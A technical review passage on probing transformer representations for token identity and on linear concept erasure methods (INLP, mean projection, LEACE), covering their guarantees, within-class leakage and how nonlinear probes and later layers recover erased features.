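Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, show how much a probe's results depend on where it is trained. They ran 408 short texts through a 12-layer BERT. For each layer, they trained a linear map and a small neural network to reconstruct a token's input embedding from that layer's vector at the token's position. A token counted as recovered if the reconstruction was closer to that token's input embedding than to any other in the same text.

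The linear map trained on the last layer recovered 93% of tokens there, while the map trained on layer 1 recovered fewer than 70% when applied to layers 11 and 12. A researcher who used only the layer 1 map throughout the model would have seen a steep drop in recovery, mostly because the directions that encode token identity change between layers. The map trained on layer 12 did even better on earlier layers than on its own.

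The texts averaged 58 tokens, so the map behind the 93% figure had to choose among only a few dozen candidates. Choosing from BERT's whole vocabulary would be harder. BERT's input embeddings also include the token's position in the text, so a map could identify the token by recovering its position alone. Brunner and colleagues doubt that this explains much of the result, because other researchers had found that BERT discards most position information after layer 3.

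They also used gradients to estimate how strongly each input token influences a given vector. The median share of influence from a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. After the last layer, another token had more influence in 30% of cases, but the linear map could still identify the position's own token in most cases.

### Token erasure in Llama

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports the most striking drop in such curves. The study used Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, two 32-layer models with vocabularies of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. For every layer, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the current token, the next token, and each of the three previous tokens. They trained the probes on 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text.

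The first test set was CounterFact, a collection of short factual prompts, such as one about Mount Passel's location in Antarctica. The test used only the prompts that the model completed correctly, 5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b. At the last token of a prompt's subject, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy on both the current and the preceding tokens collapses in the early layers. Accuracy drops much less at the first and middle tokens of the same subjects, and other tokens in the prompts show no such collapse. When the subject is a single token, accuracy on the token before it stays near 100%.

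Feucht and colleagues found the same pattern in Wikipedia articles, at the last tokens of 80,606 multi-token words and of 36,723 names of people, places and other entities, so it does not depend on CounterFact's short templates. On unseen text from the Pile, accuracy across all kinds of tokens declines more gradually.

They interpret the collapse as a side effect of combining tokens into words. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means anything close to the word. They propose that early layers gather the pieces at the last position and replace them with a representation of the whole word. The model would thus have an implicit vocabulary of words, names and set phrases in addition to its tokens.

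To find the items in this vocabulary, Feucht and colleagues defined an erasure score for any sequence of $n$ tokens. At each position, they use the probes for the tokens one and two places back to measure how far the probability of the correct token drops between layer 1 and layer 9. They add the drop if that earlier token is in the sequence and subtract it if the token comes before the sequence. They also add the drop for the last token, measured at its own position, and divide the total by $2n+1$, the number of terms.

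A high score can come from tokens inside the sequence becoming less readable or from tokens outside it becoming more readable. In a three-token sequence, four of the seven terms concern the sequence itself. If all of its tokens became completely unreadable and nothing changed outside, the score would be $4/7$, or about 0.57. The top sequence for Llama-2-7b on Pile text, "lower case", has three tokens and scored 0.74, so the tokens before it must have become easier to read between layers 1 and 9.

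Feucht and colleagues used the score to divide 500 Wikipedia articles into segments. Multi-token words or names made up 44.9% of the sequences it picked out for Llama-2-7b, but only 5% for Llama-3-8b. Many of Llama-3-8b's top sequences were longer phrases such as "gold medalists". These may be real items in the model's implicit vocabulary, but there is no reference list to check them against.

### Is the probe at fault?

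Feucht and colleagues considered whether accuracy dropped because their probes had seen too few names during training. They argue that it did not, since accuracy would then have dropped on the first and middle tokens of names as well, and the names in the test set were about as common in the probes' training data as the other sequences, with a median count of zero for both.

Their reply addresses rare tokens, but last tokens might also store the same information along different directions from other tokens, and a probe trained on a general mixture would then decode it poorly. This is less of a concern for words than for names, because last tokens of multi-token words make up nearly a third of the Wikipedia sample, so the probes were probably trained on many of them.

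Feucht and colleagues' own account leads to a better explanation, in which no information has to disappear. A tokenizer is a fixed procedure, so the exact spelling of a word determines its tokens. If the last vector represents "northeastern", anyone who knows how the tokenizer splits that word can recover all four tokens from the vector. Information would be lost only if the model merged different spellings. For example, Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four, so a vector that represented the islands but not the capital letter would not be enough to determine which tokens were in the input.

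A newly trained probe lacks this information about spelling. The median count of zero means that at least half of the test sequences never appeared in the probe's training data. If "northeastern" is one of them, the probe can't identify its last piece as "astern" from the vector unless all words ending in "astern" share some direction. A neural network trained on the same 428,000 tokens would have much the same problem. We would expect the same failure to read the pieces whether the model had recoded them as a word or deleted them.

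### The model as a nonlinear reader

Nobody seems to have published a nonlinear probe of token identity trained on the positions where Feucht and colleagues found the collapse. The nearest substitute uses the language model itself, which can spell words, to decode the vector. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) ran Llama-2-7b on Wikipedia text and took the vector at the last token of each multi-token word. They then prompted the model to repeat a word twice, with this vector in place of the word. The new prompt contained nothing else from the original text, so whatever the model correctly reproduced had to come from the vector or from a lucky guess.

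With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model regenerated every token of the word in 64% of cases. These layers are within the range where the erasure score measures the collapse. So for most words, the last vector still determines the full sequence of tokens at about the depth where linear probes stop identifying them reliably. The two studies used different samples of words, so the comparison is indirect, but it is strong evidence that the information is recoded rather than deleted.

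For 77.4% of words, the model succeeded with the vector from at least one layer. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model has no stored representation of the remaining 22.6%, but a failure of the method would produce the same result. The success rate also declines after layer 7. The method is an obvious possible cause of this decline, because the model's first layers have to process a vector from deep in the network as though it were an ordinary input embedding.

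Kaplan and colleagues' other experiments support the idea that the whole word's representation replaces that of its last piece. They split single-token words, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the vector at the last piece with the model's input embeddings. Around layer 15, the nearest embedding was that of the original word in more than 80% of cases. The vector at "ts" then resembles "cats", so a probe for "ts" would give the wrong answer. Information could actually be lost here, because the word "cats" alone is not enough to determine where the experimenters split it.

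### Linear and nonlinear probes side by side

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained linear and nonlinear probes on the same vectors in 25 models. The probes predicted a word's lexeme, or dictionary form, so the right answer for "walked" is "walk". For words split into several tokens, the probes used the last token's vector. The nonlinear probe was an MLP with one hidden layer of 64 neurons. The table gives the accuracy in percent for English, from the start of the model to the end.

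| Model and probe | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, linear | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| BERT-Base, MLP | 90.6 | 88.8 | 80.8 | 71.9 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, linear | 84.5 | 79.9 | 61.0 | 65.4 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MLP | 79.2 | 95.9 | 90.1 | 88.6 | 73.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, linear | 94.4 | 81.7 | 69.4 | 79.2 | 72.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP | 93.9 | 86.8 | 73.2 | 81.2 | 50.6 |
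| Llama-3.1-8B, linear | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MLP | 86.3 | 80.8 | 85.7 | 84.0 | 56.8 |

In the middle of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the linear probe misses 39% of words and the MLP probe only 10%, so most of the apparent loss there is due to the linear probe's limits. The gap is smaller in Gemma-2-2B, where both probes are less accurate in the middle layers.

At the end of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, the MLP does worse than the linear probe. Both take the same vectors as input, so the information must be there even though the MLP doesn't recover it. One reason may be that the MLP has only 64 hidden neurons, which reduce its input to 64 numbers, whereas the linear probe can use every dimension of the stream. The gap is largest at the last layer of the smallest GPT-2, where the MLP correctly identifies 7.5% of lexemes and the linear probe 53%.

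Li and Subramani also checked for memorization with a control task. They gave every word form a random label, trained the same kinds of probe to predict the labels, and subtracted the accuracy on random labels from the accuracy on real lexemes. Halfway through BERT-Base, the difference for the MLP was only 6.9 points, which implies that the probe got the random labels right about 74% of the time. They conclude that much of the MLP's success reflects memorization rather than linguistic structure in the vectors.

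Their conclusion matters for how a model organizes its words. In a test of deletion, however, success on the control task is evidence that much of a word's identity remains. A probe can give the arbitrary label of "walked" on test data only if the vector still distinguishes "walked" from words with other labels.

The decline is smaller for inflectional features, such as whether a noun is plural or a verb is in the past tense, which linear probes read with over 90% accuracy at nearly every depth in English. Part of the difference may arise because a probe must choose among far more lexemes than inflections. But training also makes lexemes less readable. Li and Subramani found that lexemes were easier to read early in the training of OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B than in the finished models.

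### Readability that returns

In the table, the linear probe's accuracy on Gemma-2-2B falls to 69% halfway through the model and rises again to 79% three quarters of the way through. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found a similar dip for exact token identity in newer models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Linear readability starts high in the first layers, reaches its lowest point around the middle, partly recovers, and drops again near the output. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a decline in the middle layers, where information about the rule behind a task becomes easier to recover.

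Rizwan and colleagues used a different kind of linear probe from Feucht and colleagues. It applies a learned linear map to the vector and picks the token whose input embedding points in the most similar direction. Because the embeddings come from the model, the probe can identify tokens that never appeared in its training data. Rizwan and colleagues leave nonlinear analysis of the valley to future work.

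If a token's identity becomes readable again in a later layer, that is evidence that it was never deleted from the earlier layer as a whole. By the data-processing inequality, any information a probe recovers at three quarters of the depth must already have been present in the full set of vectors halfway through, even if probes performed badly there.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) found one of the first such returns in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, and raised the separate question of whether the information had stayed at the same position. They trained the same six-layer transformer architecture on three tasks: predicting the next word, translating, and filling in hidden words, as BERT does. To estimate how much information the vectors carry about their input tokens, they took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted the vectors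 at each layer into 10,000 clusters, and computed the mutual information between cluster and token.

In the next-word model, this quantity fell steadily with depth. It fell much less in the translation model. In the fill-in model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. A second method gave similar curves. It measured, for 100 words, how often a vector's nearest neighbours came from the same word rather than from easily confused ones, such as "are" or "was" for "is".

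Voita, Sennrich and Titov point out that once a whole layer has lost information, later layers cannot regain it, and conclude that the fill-in model recovered the token from other positions. This is possible because every position in such a model can attend to every other. But a cluster label is a function of the vector, so their estimate can only understate how much information the vector holds. The clusters mostly reflect whatever varies most between vectors. If the token's identity accounted for little of that variation in the middle layers and much of it at the top, the estimate would fall and then rise again even though no information had left the position.

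In a left-to-right model, the explanation by other positions has much less room. Position $i$ receives information only from earlier positions, and these depend only on earlier tokens. Write $T_i$ for the token at position $i$, $C$ for all the tokens before it, and $h_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. Once $C$ is known, the later vector is a function of the earlier one, so for any later layer $m$

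$$I\big(T_i; h_i^{(m)} \mid C\big) \;\le\; I\big(T_i; h_i^{(l)} \mid C\big).$$

Gemma-2-2B processes text from left to right, so any information about a token in its vector at three quarters of the depth must come from the vector at the same position halfway through or from the preceding text. The recovery in probe accuracy from 69% to 79% therefore reflects either information that the middle vector already held or guesses based on context. These guesses matter because words are often predictable. A researcher could measure their share by training a predictor on the preceding text alone and comparing its accuracy with the probes'.

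The argument doesn't apply to the last drop in readability, near the output, because there is no later layer where the token could become readable again. Evidence about that drop has to come from stronger decoding methods, such as the one in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), which recovered whole prompts exactly from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small.

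## Linear concept erasure: what it removes and what it guarantees

When a probe's accuracy falls from one layer to the next, the model may have deleted the feature or encoded it in a way the probe can't detect. In concept erasure, researchers remove the feature themselves by collecting activations labelled for it, computing an edit and applying it. Because they know exactly what they changed and can check what is left, they can use the edited activations as a standard for judging a model's own apparent erasures.

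The three methods below aim to stop linear probes from detecting a feature while changing little else. Researchers developed them largely to keep classifiers from using attributes such as gender, so many of the experiments concern gender.

### Three methods

Ravfogel and coauthors introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, in *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020). It starts by training a linear classifier to predict the feature. For a yes-or-no feature, the classifier has a weight vector $w$ and decides according to $w \cdot x$ plus a constant. INLP removes the component along $w$ from every activation:

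$$x \;\mapsto\; x - \frac{w\cdot x}{\|w\|^2}\, w .$$

The classifier now computes the same number for every input, so it can no longer predict the feature. A new classifier trained on the edited vectors can often still predict it from other directions. INLP therefore trains a new classifier, projects out its direction as well, and repeats until no new classifier beats guessing the most common class.

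Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, using words with a male or female bias. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds reduced it to 54.4%, whereas removing ten hand-picked directions, such as the difference between "woman" and "man", reduced it only to 80.7%.

INLP can need many more rounds than this. For BERT's vectors of short biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers. One reason is that the best direction for telling two classes apart is usually not the direction in which their averages differ. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two class means. After one round, the difference is

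$$\delta - \frac{w\cdot\delta}{\|w\|^2}\,w ,$$

which is zero only if $w$ is parallel to $\delta$. Whatever remains gives the next classifier something to find.

Mean projection, from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022), uses $\delta$ in place of $w$ and stops after one projection. On similar gender data, it protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the words' nearest neighbours less. For a feature with several classes, a common method is to compute the difference between each class's mean and the mean of all the other activations, then project out all these directions together. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, warn that a few extreme activations can shift a class mean and change the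 direction removed.

Mean projection makes the class means equal, but usually not with the smallest possible edit. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived the smallest one and called it least-squares concept erasure:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu), \qquad W = \big(\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2}\big)^{+}, \qquad P = (W\Sigma_{XY})(W\Sigma_{XY})^{+}.$$

Here $x$ is one activation vector, $X$ is the activation as a random vector, and $\mu$ is its mean. The label $Y$ is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of $X$, and $\Sigma_{XY}$ is the cross-covariance matrix of $X$ and $Y$. The superscript $+$ marks the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. $W$ is the whitening matrix, and $P$ projects onto the directions in which the whitened activations covary with the label.

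LEACE first subtracts the mean from $x$ and multiplies by $W$, which removes correlations between directions and gives each the same variance. It then uses $P$ to pick out the part that covaries with the feature, multiplies that part by $W^{+}$ to return it to the original coordinates, and subtracts the result from $x$. Among all edits of the form $Ax+b$ that make the class means equal, LEACE changes the activations least in mean squared distance.

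### Four points in a plane

Belrose and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Let $x_1$ and the feature $Y$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, independently and with equal probability, and let $x_2 = x_1 + Y$. The table shows the four possible points before and after each edit, with the class means in the last two rows.

| $Y$ | Original | One round of INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
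| +1 | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| +1 | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Mean for +1 | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Mean for −1 | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

A linear classifier can compute $Y$ perfectly as $x_2 - x_1$, so INLP projects out the direction $(-1, 1)$. The class means still differ afterwards, and a threshold of 1 on either coordinate classifies three of the four points correctly, so a second round of INLP removes the only direction left. This moves all four points to the origin and erases $x_1$ along with $Y$.

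Mean projection sets $x_2$ to zero, which moves the points by a mean squared distance of 2. LEACE replaces $x_2$ with $x_1$, for a distance of 1. It moves the points less because $x_1$ helps predict $x_2$, so it only subtracts the remainder, $x_2 - x_1$, which is $Y$. Both methods leave $x_1$ readable and make the points for the two classes coincide, so in this example they remove $Y$ completely.

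For a yes-or-no feature, mean projection and LEACE produce vectors that differ only by an invertible linear map. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that if two projections remove the same directions, a linear model retrained on either set of vectors makes the same predictions, provided that the training puts no penalty on large weights. A researcher who wants to know what a new linear probe could recover can therefore use either method. The choice matters when the vectors are passed to a model that isn't retrained, such as the later layers of a trained language model. Since different projections can remove the same directions, Holstege and colleagues design one that removes the same directions as LEACE but preserves the activations' covariance with a second feature that the researcher wants to keep.

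### Why equal means defeat a linear probe

A set of activations is linearly guarded for a feature if no linear predictor of the feature has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss. Belrose and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation. Log loss is convex in a linear probe's scores, so guarded activations contain no linearly usable information about the feature.

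To see why equal means are enough, let a probe compute the scores $AX + b$, and let $\mu_y$ be the mean activation in class $y$. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(AX+b,\,y)\,\big|\,Y=y\big] \;\ge\; L(A\mu_y+b,\,y).$$

If every $\mu_y$ equals the overall mean $\mu$, the right side is the loss from predicting the scores $A\mu+b$ for every input. So every linear probe has at least as high a loss as some constant predictor.

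Conversely, suppose the means differ, and take a yes-or-no feature coded as 1 and 0, with a share $p$ of ones. Start with a logistic probe whose weights are all zero and which always predicts $p$, the best constant. The gradient of its log loss with respect to the weights is

$$\mathbb{E}[(p-Y)X] = -p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

This is not zero, so a small step of the weights towards $\mu_1-\mu_0$ lowers the loss, and the probe now beats the constant.

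The class means are equal exactly when the cross-covariance matrix $\Sigma_{XY}$ is zero. An edit $Ax+b$ changes this matrix to $A\Sigma_{XY}$, so it guards the feature if and only if $A\Sigma_{XY}=0$.

Guardedness in this sense does not limit a classifier's accuracy. The scrambled pair $a$ and $b$ has equal class means, but a hard threshold still classifies 75% of cases correctly. The pair is therefore not guarded under the 2020 definition by Ravfogel and colleagues, which is based on accuracy.

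### How much else the edit removes

For a feature with $k$ classes, $\Sigma_{XY}$ has rank at most $k-1$, so an eraser never needs to remove more than $k-1$ dimensions. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech categories from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a linear classifier could still predict the category better than by always guessing the most common one.

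Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compared all three methods on BERT. The table gives the number of directions each method projected out and the average cosine between a vector before and after the edit.

| Feature (classes) | Directions, INLP | Directions, mean projection and LEACE | Cosine, INLP | Cosine, mean projection | Cosine, LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (41) | 779 | 41 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
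| Fine part of speech (45) | 765 | 45 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Coarse part of speech (12) | 240 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

BERT's vectors have 768 entries, so INLP's 779 directions for grammatical relations cannot all be independent. Even so, the rank of the test data fell from 739 to 110. Rank is a rough measure here, since it rose by 17 after mean projection on coarse parts of speech. A projection cannot raise rank, so that increase must come from numerical error. The cosines are more trustworthy, and for the two features with many classes they show that INLP changes the vectors far more than the other methods.

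Excess removal makes an erasure hard to interpret. If the model behaves differently afterwards, the cause may be the erased feature or anything else that lay along the removed directions. Tests of deletion have the same problem, as a nonlinear probe may fail on the remaining 110 dimensions because the edit destroyed most of the vector, not because it removed the feature. *Shielded Representations* (2023) reports that every INLP projection also shortens the vectors, which approach zero after enough rounds. Haghighatkhah and colleagues observed that most of INLP's effects came after linear classifiers had stopped working, which is a good argument against running extra rounds as a precaution.

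Even a single direction can carry information besides the feature being erased. When Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of biographies, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) measures this kind of side effect by the share of a second feature's readability that is lost when LEACE erases the first.

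### New data and other activations

The edit makes the class means exactly equal only on the data used to compute it. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) erased attributes such as smiling from the vectors that four image models produced for celebrity photographs. They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random example with the attribute above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance. Linear probes always scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data but averaged between 0.538 and 0.554 on new photographs, depending on the image model. The remaining difference in means grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of fitting examples. It can also grow if the new inputs differ in kind from the fitting data.

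The guarantee also covers only the edited vectors. Other positions in the text may still hold the feature, and attention can copy it back. When erasing at every layer, each edit changes what the later layers receive, so Belrose and colleagues worked through the layers in order, computing each edit after applying the earlier ones. In early runs, the vectors at some layers grew without limit because LEACE, unlike an orthogonal projection, can lengthen a vector. They fixed this by mixing LEACE with an orthogonal projection that removes the same directions.

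Nonlinear probes lie outside the guarantee altogether, and they often recover the feature after LEACE.

### Leakage within a class

Ravfogel and colleagues warned in 2020 that gender might still be readable among the nurses' biographies even when it is unreadable across the whole set of biographies. He and colleagues have now proved that some such leakage is unavoidable under common conditions.

Suppose a model stores a person's job in one coordinate, $t$, with $+1$ for nurses and $-1$ for surgeons, and gender in another, $g$, with $+1$ for women and $-1$ for men. Half the people are nurses, and women make up 90% of the nurses and 10% of the surgeons. The correlation between $t$ and $g$ is then 0.8. If a researcher uses LEACE to erase gender, the formula gives

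$$(t,\,g) \;\mapsto\; (t - 0.8\,g,\; 0).$$

After LEACE, the first coordinate, which encodes job, is 0.2 for female nurses, 1.8 for male nurses, −1.8 for female surgeons and −0.2 for male surgeons. Women average $0.9 \times 0.2 - 0.1 \times 1.8 = 0$ and men also average 0, so across the whole group no linear probe has a lower log loss than a constant guess. But among nurses, a threshold at 1 separates women from men perfectly. This is because the job coordinate originally predicted gender, and LEACE cancelled that correlation by mixing gender into the coordinate with the opposite sign.

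All four values are different, so the edited vector still determines gender, and its mutual information with gender is still one bit. LEACE deleted the feature completely in the four-point example and deletes none of it here, although the activations are linearly guarded in both cases.

In general, let $q$ be the share of examples in task class 1. Within task class $i$, let $c_i$ be the covariance between the edited activations and the feature, $\rho_i$ the share of examples with the feature, and $m_i$ the mean activation. The overall covariance is the sum of a part within the classes and a part between them. Guardedness sets the total to zero, so

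$$(1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 = -\,q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(m_1-m_0).$$

If the feature is more common in one class than the other, and the class means still differ, the right side is not zero. The feature then covaries with the activations within at least one class, and a linear probe trained on that class alone can detect it.

He and colleagues measured this on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the feature to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors often insert to treat one. They fitted and tested LEACE on the same vectors, so the overall guarantee held exactly. A linear probe that also received the diagnosis still scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnosis groups. A variant of LEACE that removes the covariance within each group brought these scores to 0.502 and 0.483. The linear leak is small here, but it occurs because standard LEACE targets the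 overall covariance, not because of sampling error.

The variant cannot provide overall guardedness, because the diagnosis itself predicts the tube. However, it reduces task performance less than LEACE does. On new images, a linear probe for a collapsed lung scored 0.907 on the original vectors, 0.731 after LEACE and 0.865 after the variant.

These experiments used image models, but the equation holds for any vectors, including those in a language model's residual stream. Even if a probe trained on all tokens can no longer detect whether a word is plural, a probe trained only on verbs may still succeed.

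### Classifiers that reveal an erased feature

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) examines whether a linear classifier trained for another purpose on guarded activations can reveal the erased feature through its answers. For a yes-or-no feature and a classifier with two possible answers, the paper proves that it cannot, but only if the activations are guarded against probes that apply a hard threshold. LEACE does not ensure this. After the edit in the example above, a classifier that answers "nurse" whenever the coordinate is positive is always right about the job, and guessing "woman" for each "nurse" and "man" for each "surgeon" gives the right gender 90% of the time.

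A classifier with more than two possible answers can reveal the feature completely even if hard thresholds fail too. The paper's example resembles the scrambled pair $a$ and $b$, with plural subjects in two opposite quadrants of the plane and singular subjects in the other two. A classifier with one answer per quadrant computes four weighted sums, each with the same average for plural and singular subjects. It then outputs the answer with the highest sum, which is a nonlinear step. That answer identifies the quadrant and therefore whether the subject is singular or plural.

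Even if no linear probe can read a feature from the final residual stream, the feature may still affect which token the model predicts. Earlier work assumed that a language model's unembedding could not recover a linearly erased feature because the unembedding is linear. But the softmax that turns its scores into probabilities is nonlinear, and together they form a classifier with tens of thousands of possible outputs.

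## What nonlinear probes find after linear erasure, and how later layers restore it

LEACE makes the class means equal, so a feature can survive it if the classes differ in some other way. For example, suppose class 0 sits at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, class 1 sits at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and all four points are equally common. Both class means are at the origin, so LEACE changes nothing, and a fitted logistic probe gives each class a probability of one half at every point. A hand-picked line, such as $y = 1/2$ with class 1 above it, still classifies three of the four points correctly.

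The quantity $|x|-|y|$, however, is 1 for class 0 and −1 for class 1, and four ReLU neurons can compute it:

$$|x|-|y| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(y)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-y).$$

Once an MLP has written this number into the residual stream along a third direction, a linear probe reads the class perfectly.

That third direction can be the one a researcher has just erased. Suppose the stream has a third coordinate $z$, which is 1 for class 0 and −1 for class 1. LEACE sets $z$ to zero and leaves $x$ and $y$ alone, because neither covaries with the class or with $z$. If the next MLP has the four neurons and writes their result along $z$, it restores the stream exactly to its state before the erasure.

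The four points are the scrambled pair $a$ and $b$ from earlier, turned by 45 degrees and rescaled. In this form it is easy to see that the classes differ in their covariance, since class 0 varies only along $x$ and class 1 only along $y$. Real activations form clouds rather than points. If both clouds are Gaussian, with the same mean $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$, the best possible reader of an activation $h$ compares the two densities:

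$$\log\frac{p_1(h)}{p_0(h)} = \tfrac12 (h-\mu)^\top\big(\Sigma_0^{-1}-\Sigma_1^{-1}\big)(h-\mu) + \text{constant}.$$

The formula is quadratic in $h-\mu$ and has no linear term. When class 0 is stretched along $x$ and class 1 equally along $y$, the formula reduces to checking whether $|x|$ or $|y|$ is larger. If each cloud is three times as long as it is wide, this check is right about 80% of the time. Additional pairs of directions with the same pattern can raise the accuracy.

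### A covariance code in a vision transformer

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found a code of this kind in DINOv2, an image transformer. They used pictures of birds against land or water and applied LEACE at layer 9 to erase information about the background. Every test bird appears once on land and once on water, so a probe cannot infer the background from the bird. At layer 9, a newly trained linear probe had an AUROC of 0.59, where 0.5 is chance, while a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Within two more layers, a linear probe could read the background again.

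After LEACE, the land and water images had the same mean activation, but the two groups' activations still varied most in different directions. A nonlinear probe limited to the two directions of greatest variance reached 0.842. Small differences in many of the vector's 384 dimensions would explain why the probe on the full vector did so much better.

Fel and colleagues also explain why such a code would be there at all. Let $b$ be the part of a ReLU neuron's input that comes from the feature, and $a$ the part that comes from everything else. Flipping the sign of $b$ changes the neuron's output, and half of that change is

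$$\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)\big] = \tfrac12\, b + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{sign}(ab)\,\min(|a|,|b|).$$

Linear erasure removes the first term. The second has the sign of the product $ab$, and it is uncorrelated with $b$ if $a$ and $b$ are independent and symmetric around zero. A probe or later layer that can get the sign of $a$ from elsewhere in the vector can still recover the sign of $b$. A network can carry this kind of code without any training. In a small ReLU network with random weights, a linear probe could not recover the feature after erasure, but an MLP probe recovered it with an $R^2$ of 0.94 to 0.95 (the share of the feature's variance that the probe explains).

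The DINOv2 result is harder to interpret because the researchers kept training the network with the eraser in place. When they trained their small network with a frequently refitted eraser, the nonlinear code's share of the activations roughly tripled. DINOv2 may have adapted similarly. If so, a frozen network would hold a weaker code or take more layers to make the feature readable again.

The nonlinear probe shows that later MLPs could have decoded the background from layer 9, but it doesn't show that they did, because attention can also restore a feature.

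### Copying from other positions

If a researcher erases the subject's grammatical number from the residual stream at the verb, attention can copy it back from the subject's position. A linear probe can then find the number one layer later, even if the edit left no nonlinear encoding of it at the verb.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) edited the language model Qwen2.5-7B. They changed only the final-layer vector at the last token, because an edit in an earlier layer is partly undone when attention in later layers reads from unedited positions.

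Erased information returned fastest in an astronomy model. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied AION-1, a transformer with a twelve-block encoder. Each galaxy enters the model as 585 tokens, nine for measurements such as its brightness in various colours and 576 for image patches. They erased the galaxy's spatial extent, which they measured by how much of its light falls outside a small central circle. They averaged each galaxy's 585 vectors after the first block, fitted LEACE to the averages, and applied the resulting edit to every token.

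On new galaxies, the edit reduced the $R^2$ of a linear probe on the averaged vector from 0.903 to about zero. A control edit, fitted to shuffled labels, left it at 0.902. After the attention part of the second block, the probe's $R^2$ rose back to 0.909, compared with 0.912 without erasure.

Since the feature returned before the second block's MLP had run, that MLP cannot have decoded it. Copying across positions fits the result better, because the eraser's guarantee covers only the average over tokens. For example, suppose one token holds $+s$ along some direction and another holds $-s$, where $s$ is the galaxy's extent. The average along that direction is always zero, so the eraser leaves that direction unchanged. If an attention head gives the first token a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, and copies that direction, it adds $0.6s$ to both. The average is then $0.6s$, which a linear probe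 can read. Something similar could easily happen with images, where a galaxy's extent depends on how its light is spread over the patches and each patch has its own token.

This is an inference from the timing and from how the eraser works. Zhang and colleagues say their measurements do not establish whether the encoder recomputes the erased representation or forms a different one. Attention could have done some of the decoding too, because its weights depend on the vectors through a softmax, which makes it nonlinear. A nonlinear probe of the erased vectors would have helped to settle the matter, but the paper reports none. The result does show that the edited tokens together still held nearly all the information the probe had used, because the researchers edited every token and the later layers had no other input.

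The restored version of spatial extent was evidently less useful to the later blocks than the original, even though a linear probe could read it nearly as well. The researchers also probed for redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light by the expansion of the universe, which the encoder helps to predict. Erasing spatial extent lowered the $R^2$ for redshift from 0.820 to 0.715. After the next attention step, it had nearly recovered, at 0.817 against 0.823 in the normal run. But the gap widened again in the later blocks, and by the end of the encoder the $R^2$ was 0.865 instead of 0.918. The control edit lowered it by only 0.011.

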